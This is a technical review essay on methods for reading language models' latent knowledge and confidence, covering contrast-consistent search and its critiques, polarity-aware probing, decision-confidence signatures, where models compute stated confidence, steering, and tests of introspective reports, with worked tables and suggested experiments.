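Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It takes four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activation for each version.
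2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability, p(Yes) or p(No), that this version is true.
4. Answer the question from the average of p(Yes) and 1 − p(No).

Step 2 subtracts the averages because the most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word, and a probe could satisfy the training objective just by detecting it. Along any one direction, the subtraction removes a constant bias towards "Yes" or "No", so it works like a threshold correction and does not help choose the direction.

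Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + [the smaller of p(Yes) and p(No)]².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one. The second discourages the useless solution in which both are 0.5.

| p(Yes) | p(No) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
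| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows give opposite answers and have the same loss. The loss can't distinguish a probe that labels every statement correctly from one that labels every statement incorrectly, so CCS can at best sort statements into two groups without showing which group is true.

Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy. This is reasonable for testing whether a direction exists, but a reported accuracy can never fall below 50%, and a readout that is right 30% of the time counts as 70% accurate. They also suggest a way to find the sign without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, exactly one is true, so "both are true" must be false and "at least one is true" must be true. This works only if the model represents such combinations and the groups reflect truth.

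Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers scored 62.8%, or 67.2% after Burns and colleagues moved the threshold so that each answer came up half the time. Moving the threshold alone therefore produced about half of CCS's gain over the raw answers. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%.

### Any salient feature will do

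The main objection is that many features besides truth satisfy the same consistency rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal, both terms of the loss are zero if p(Yes) is 1 and p(No) is 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for the rest. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe will find such solutions, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

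They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The accuracy of CCS on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. (They may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.)

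In a third test, Alice categorised texts correctly except when they were about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave her wrong answer on company texts while doing well on the others. As with negated statements, the reversal is confined to one kind of question, so changing the probe's sign cannot fix it.

CCS also made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, without using the consistency rule. This suggests that CCS's predictions depend mostly on the paired prompts rather than the rule. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that normalization (step 2) removes the most prominent difference between the versions, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect future consistency rules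 to have similar trouble, because a model that can simulate other people's beliefs will represent those beliefs consistently too.

### The polarity-aware version

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extend CCS to pairs of safe and harmful statements and apply it to 16 models. Each statement again appears with "Yes" and with "No", which gives four probabilities. If a probe accepts a safe statement, it should also accept the rejection of its harmful counterpart. The Contradiction Index measures failures of this kind:

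CI = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No).

A second measure, Polar Consistency, compares p(safe, Yes) with p(harmful, No), and p(safe, No) with p(harmful, Yes). It is close to zero when the paired probabilities match and negative when "Yes" and "No" favour different sides. Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate both measures with invented probabilities.

| Probe favours | Safe, Yes | Safe, No | Harmful, Yes | Harmful, No | Polar Consistency | CI |
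|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe statements | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Harmful statements | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

The opposite cases get nearly the same scores, so the new measures test whether a readout is coherent but still don't determine its sign.

The probes do respond to negation. In the larger models, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed Polar Consistency by 0.27 and the Contradiction Index by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.03 and 0.07 when the statements were formulated differently. This result makes it less likely that the probes react only to an extra word in the sentence. It does not show that they detect beliefs, since a probe for hostile content would also respond when "not" disappears from "are not inferior".

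### What a threshold can repair

The AUROC of the answer scores, computed separately for each kind of question, largely determines which repair can work.

| AUROC of the scores | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| High, but nearly all answers the same | Qwen3-0.6B on the logic questions | A new threshold, which needs no labels if the base rate is known |
| Reliably below 0.5 on every kind of question | A CCS probe with the wrong sign | Reversing the sign, which needs a few labels |
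| Above 0.5 on some kinds and below it on others | Apertus base model on simple and negated statements | A new direction, fitted to labels from every kind |
| Near 0.5, with a good probe | OLMo 3 on genuine and fake hotel reviews | A new direction, fitted to labels |

In the last example, also from Laubrock, OLMo 3's answers about the reviews had a d' of 0.13 before post-training and 0.00 after it, while its probes scored 2.80 and 2.69.

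Choosing a readout's sign takes few labels. If a readout is right 71% of the time with the correct sign, a majority vote over 21 independent labelled questions picks the wrong sign about 2% of the time. Finding a new direction among thousands of coordinates takes many more labels, which should cover every kind of text the readout will be used on.

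## Testing whether a confidence signal is the model's own evidence

A readout can have the right sign, threshold and scale and still predict correctness only because it detects hard questions. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models definitions in English and Chinese and asked for the word. Probes on the hidden state predicted which words a model would fail to name with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72. The average failure rate of five other models on the same word, a measure of difficulty that uses nothing from inside the tested model, reached 0.86 to 0.93. In Chinese, a classifier that used only word frequency, length, token count and the item's source also outperformed every probe.

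A stricter test has to hold difficulty fixed. Kumaran and colleagues do this by building questions of known difficulty and testing whether the margin between two answers behaves like the evidence behind the choice. They take their predictions from statistical decision confidence, a framework neuroscientists developed to study how animals and people judge their own decisions.

### Four signatures of noisy evidence

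Each image favours one of two answers by a known amount, the stimulus strength Δ, which is positive for answer A and negative for answer B. The observer doesn't have access to Δ itself, only to a noisy version of it:

d = Δ + ε.

The observer answers A if d is above zero, and its confidence is the probability that this answer is right, which grows with the size of d. If the margin is an increasing function of d, it should have four signatures:

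1. The more an image favours A, the more often the model answers A.
2. The signed margin rises with the signed strength.
3. Among images of equal strength, answers with larger margins are right more often.
4. As strength grows, the average size of the margin rises on correct trials and falls on errors.

The first two signatures only require the score to follow what the image shows, so many heuristic scores would have them. The other two depend on how the evidence varies when the strength stays the same.

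To derive them, let the noise be a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let images favour A and B equally often. At strength Δ, the evidence then forms two bell curves centred at Δ and −Δ, so d' is 2Δ. The earlier formula for a calibrated probability gives the chance that an answer with evidence of size x is right:

1 / (1 + exp(−2Δx)).

The third signature is that, at the same strength, answers with larger evidence are right more often. At a strength of 1, answers with evidence of size 0.5 are right 73% of the time, and answers with evidence of size 2 are right 98% of the time.

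For the fourth, average the size of d separately over correct trials and errors. Write φ for the height of the bell curve and Φ, as before, for its cumulative distribution. With Δ above zero, the averages are

- Δ + φ(Δ)/Φ(Δ) on correct trials, and
- φ(Δ)/Φ(−Δ) − Δ on errors.

| Strength | Accuracy | Average size of d, correct trials | Average size of d, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
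| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

On a strong image, noise must shift the evidence a long way to cause an error, and it seldom shifts it much further. Average confidence on correct answers and average confidence on errors therefore form a sideways V when plotted against image strength, a pattern Kumaran and colleagues call the folded-X.

The models have no such noise, because the same image always produces the same logits. Kumaran and colleagues therefore made many images at each strength and varied irrelevant details, such as a random texture or the exact position of a shape. The resulting "noise" comes partly from the images. Some textures may mislead any model, so images of the same strength can still differ in difficulty. Comparing one model's margins with a second model's on the same images would show how much of the remaining variation is specific to the first model.

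### Patches, cities and blurred scenes

In three visual tasks, the models judged which of two noisy patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round. In a fourth task, they judged from memory which of two cities had the larger population, with strength measured by the logarithm of the population ratio.

Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B answered directly. Gemini Flash 3 wrote out its reasoning first, and its logits saturate once it has written its answer. Kumaran and colleagues therefore cut off its reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for the answer at that point.

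The table gives the slope of the margin's size against strength. The units differ between rows, so only the signs are comparable.

| Model and task | Slope, correct trials | Slope, errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, circle size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Gemma 3, contrast | +48.7 | flat |
| Gemma 3, shape | +58.8 | −34.6 |
| Gemma 4, contrast | +58.5 | −12.8 |
| Gemini Flash 3, contrast | +13.8 | −19.1 |
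| Qwen2.5-VL, cities | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3, cities | +0.68 | −0.59 |

Gemma 3's flat error slope on contrast was the only exception to the folded-X among these tasks. The third signature held for every model. On the contrast task, strength alone predicted whether Qwen was right with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.907 for the size of the margin and 0.926 for the two together.

A signal can have all four signatures and still predict errors poorly, because the signatures describe how the signal relates to the model's evidence, and that evidence may be weak. Qwen chose the larger city only 61.8% of the time, and the size of its margin predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.59.

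A strong response bias also limits the test. Kumaran and colleagues left out Gemma 4's results on circle size, where bias kept the model's accuracy near 51%. On the shape task, they measured strength from each model's own boundary between "angular" and "round", so a misplaced boundary could not count as an error.

Kumaran and colleagues also let Qwen withhold its contrast judgments, telling it to do so if it thought an answer had less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of them, and 99.95% of the rest were right, compared with 92.2% overall. They describe this as near-optimal, which is fair as a description of how Qwen ranked its answers. But 91.2% of the withheld answers were also right, so a model that followed the instruction with accurate probabilities would have given most of them. On 91.6% of trials, Qwen's decision matched that of a rule that withholds the answers with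 the smallest margins, but two unrelated rules that each withheld 87.7% of the answers would agree on 78%.

The full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen and Gemini questions about computer-generated scenes, such as whether two groups had the same number of objects, and blurred the images by varying amounts. The size of the margin still helped to predict correctness, raising the AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072 over blur alone. On correct trials, the margins grew as the images became sharper. On errors, they stayed about the same in three of the four combinations of model and task, and grew in the fourth.

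Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether this counts against their interpretation. Blur removes information instead of favouring one answer, so nobody knows how much evidence a given blur level should produce, and the interpretation no longer firmly predicts the folded-X. This seems right, but it also means the test can't yet support the interpretation on questions where the evidence has no known scale, which includes most questions people ask.

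### What a change of scale would leave intact

Multiplying every margin by the same positive number preserves all four signatures, because it only multiplies both slopes in the folded-X by that number. The signatures therefore provide no information about calibration.

These experiments also can't show whether the scale adapts to the noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the probability of being right becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−2Δx/σ²)). At a strength of 1, evidence of size 2 gives a 98% probability of being right when σ is 1, but only 73% when σ is 2. A margin that carried raw evidence would be equally large in both cases, whereas a true probability would be lower in the second. Telling the two apart would require varying the noise independently of the strength, which these experiments did not do.

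A scale that depends on the image is more damaging. Suppose the model multiplies its evidence by 1, 2 and 3 at strengths of 0, 1 and 2. Its choices don't change, its signed margins still rise with strength, and the order within each strength stays the same, so the first three signatures still appear. But the average margin on errors now rises with strength, from 0.80 to 1.05 to 1.12. This could explain the results on blurred scenes if sharper images produce larger logits. Recording the size of the logits at each blur level would be an easy check.

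If the scale instead varies at random among images of equal strength, the third signature weakens, because some large margins then come from weak evidence.

### Where a model computes its stated confidence

The margin determines the answer, but many users see only the confidence a model states in words, which may have another source. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced that source, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer and a request to rate its confidence in that answer. The model might compute its confidence only when it reaches the request, or it might compute it while processing the answer and retrieve it later.

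Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the line break after the answer contains no information about the later request for a confidence rating. If changing that activation shifts the stated confidence in the expected direction, something like confidence must already be represented there. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues extracted directions that separate high-confidence from low-confidence trials and added them to the activations at different positions.

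| Position | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | None |
| First token of the answer | None |
| Last token of the answer | Clear |
| Line break after the answer | Clear, strongest at layers 21–25 |
| Token after that line break | None |
| Earlier colon in the rating instructions | None |
| Final colon, just before the rating | Clear, strongest at layers 30–35 |

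The null result at the colon before the answer matters most for whether the confidence signal is the model's own evidence, because the activation there produces the logits for the answer's first token. The result suggests that the stated confidence is not simply a copy of the signal that determined the answer.

Transplanting activations gave the same result. When the line-break activation from a low-confidence trial replaced the one in a high-confidence trial, the stated confidence fell. Inserting an activation from another question can itself disrupt the model, so swaps between two high-confidence trials served as a control. Swaps between trials with different confidence levels had a larger effect than these control swaps.

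To trace how information reaches the confidence rating, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions in a shorter prompt. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed the rating on about 21% of trials, compared with about 10% for a control position. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. In the original, longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no clear effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the more than a hundred tokens in between.

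Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the line-break activation explained 38%. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence was worse than the average log-probability at separating right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

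The answer was already fixed text in the prompt, so none of these interventions could have changed it. They give good evidence of how the model produces its report, but they don't test whether the model bases that report on the evidence that led to the answer.

### The gap between accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared two probes in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. Both worked well in Qwen2.5-7B, but their weight vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

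Miao and Ungar infer that the model keeps the signals separate and that its stated confidence does not use its knowledge. The angle between the probes is weak evidence for this on its own. If two coordinates of an activation always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first is at right angles to a probe that reads only the second, yet both rank the questions identically. Comparing the two probes' scores on the same questions would be more informative.

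The angle also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar computed directions as differences between group averages, the cosine reached +0.26 for prompts that asked only for a confidence rating, but fell as low as −0.63 for prompts that asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect". But they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the reversal must come from the request to solve the problem.

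Adding the confidence direction to the activations greatly changed the models' stated confidence. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% with strong negative steering and 99% with strong positive steering. The prompt included an instruction not to solve the problem, so steering could not have changed an answer. When the model had to both solve the problem and state its confidence, stronger steering also lowered its accuracy. That could mean that the direction carries evidence the model needs, or just that steering damaged its reasoning.

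Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. Mistral's calibration error fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points, and Qwen's from 36.0 to 10.7. This is useful if the reader sees only the model's text. But the steered statement mostly relays the probe's estimate, so the fair baseline is the probe's own calibration error, which Miao and Ungar leave out of their comparison.

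### Dividing what a model reports by what a probe recovers

A natural way to measure such a gap is to divide the information in the report by the information in the activations. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a ratio of this kind for a different sort of report. The experiments altered a model's internal computation on some trials but not on others, called shams, and asked the model whether anything had changed.

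None of the eight models distinguished altered trials from sham trials, with a pooled d' of zero over 508 pairs. In a larger test of two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs. Linear probes on the same layer detected the alterations with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. A copy of Qwen that Ferrara trained to report such changes classified all 200 test trials correctly, so the test can detect accurate reports when a model produces them.

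The extraction ratio is

ρ = report margin / probe margin.

The report margin is the rate of "something changed" answers on altered trials minus the rate on shams. The probe margin is the probe's accuracy minus 0.5. A perfect report has a margin of 1 and a perfect probe a margin of 0.5, so the ratio of report margin to probe margin is 2 when both are perfect. Halving the report margin puts the two on the same scale, and for yes/no reports the halved margin equals the AUROC minus 0.5. Ferrara gives no values for the ratio, but the published figures imply about 0.001 for Qwen (0.0005/0.458) and about 0.004 for Mistral (0.0011/0.250).

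The ratio becomes unreliable when the probe margin is small. With shuffled labels, Ferrara's probe margins had a standard deviation of about 0.075, because each test used only 48 activations. If the halved report margin is 0.02 and the true probe margin is 0.05, the ratio should be 0.4. Overestimating the probe margin by one standard deviation gives 0.16 instead, and underestimating it by the same amount gives −0.8. Ferrara therefore excludes sites where the probe detects almost no signal, and notes that meta-d'/d' has the same weakness. Publishing both margins with their intervals is safer, with the ratio added only where the probe margin is well above zero.

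A low ratio here also doesn't show that stated confidence doesn't depend on evidence, because an alteration imposed from outside may be very different from ordinary uncertainty. Qwen denied any change on every trial, but its average confidence in the denial was 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham. Its confidence distinguished the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara warns that an alteration can change the output tokens directly, without any part of the model reading its own state, and that may explain the confidence result.

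### The feeling of knowing

Xia and colleagues studied a more natural failure, modelled on having a word on the tip of the tongue. For one definition, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, when the right word was "unilateralism". When told that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 samples. Across all the English failures, giving the correct first letter raised the share of recovered words by 50 percentage points over a second try without it. Many failures were therefore not plain ignorance, although the letter may have helped the models search for a fitting word rather than retrieve one they had already selected.

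Before each attempt, the models also rated how likely they were to recognise the word among four options. The table shows how well this rating and four computed signals predicted whether a model would fail to name the word, for four models in both languages.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated rating from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Probability of "Yes" to a similar question | 0.52–0.70 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.58–0.72 |
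| Probability that the model's own answer is correct | 0.72–0.84 |
| Entropy of 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |

The stated rating performed at or near chance, even when the prompt urged the model to use the full range. Each model used only 3 to 19 different values, which would lose much of any ranking the model might have had. The last two signals have an unfair advantage because they require the model to produce answers first. The probability of "Yes" and the probe did better than the rating without requiring those answers.

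The rating was about recognition, so predicting naming failures is not quite the right test of it. But among the words that models failed to name, the rating was also near chance (0.48 to 0.56) at separating those they could recognise from those they could not. The computed signals were mostly no better at this, so although they predict wrong names, they do not reliably show whether the model has some knowledge of the word.

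### What steering can and cannot show

If adding a direction changes the stated confidence, some part of the model that produces the statement responds to that direction, but the answer may be unaffected. A direction can also change answers without carrying evidence, as in the FlipAct experiments, where steering mainly moved the criterion. The concept swaps of Gong and colleagues are more informative about whether the model uses a representation, because the answers changed to fit the new concept.

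Simply adding a direction is therefore a weak test. A better one removes the differences between questions along that direction:

1. Use two-option questions of known strength, and have the model answer and then state its confidence.
2. Before the model answers, replace each activation's component along the direction with the average over all the questions.
3. Let the model answer again, and measure the sensitivity of its answers and the type-2 AUROC of its stated confidence at each strength.
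4. Repeat this with random directions, chosen to disturb the output by the same amount.

Suppose the answers start with a d' of 2 and an unbiased threshold, and the stated confidence makes full use of the evidence.

| What the direction carries | Accuracy afterwards | Type-2 AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that varies between questions | 84% | 0.80 |
| Only what the report uses | 84% | 0.50 |
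| Evidence worth half of the d' | 69% | 0.66 |

In the second row, the direction affects the model's reports about its answers but not the answers themselves. In the third, both measures fall. If they fall no more than they do with the random directions, the drop suggests general damage.

Unchanged accuracy is not conclusive, because the same evidence may be present elsewhere in the model. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that averaging the activation at the line break had little effect in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, because the written reasoning also carried information about confidence. The replacement should therefore cover several layers and positions before anyone concludes that the answer doesn't depend on the direction.

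A fall in both measures also doesn't prove that the confidence report depends directly on the evidence, since worse answers may be harder to judge for other reasons. A further run can test this by keeping the new answers but restoring the original component just before the model states its confidence. If the report depends on that evidence, stated confidence should drop most on the answers that the replacement turned from right to wrong.
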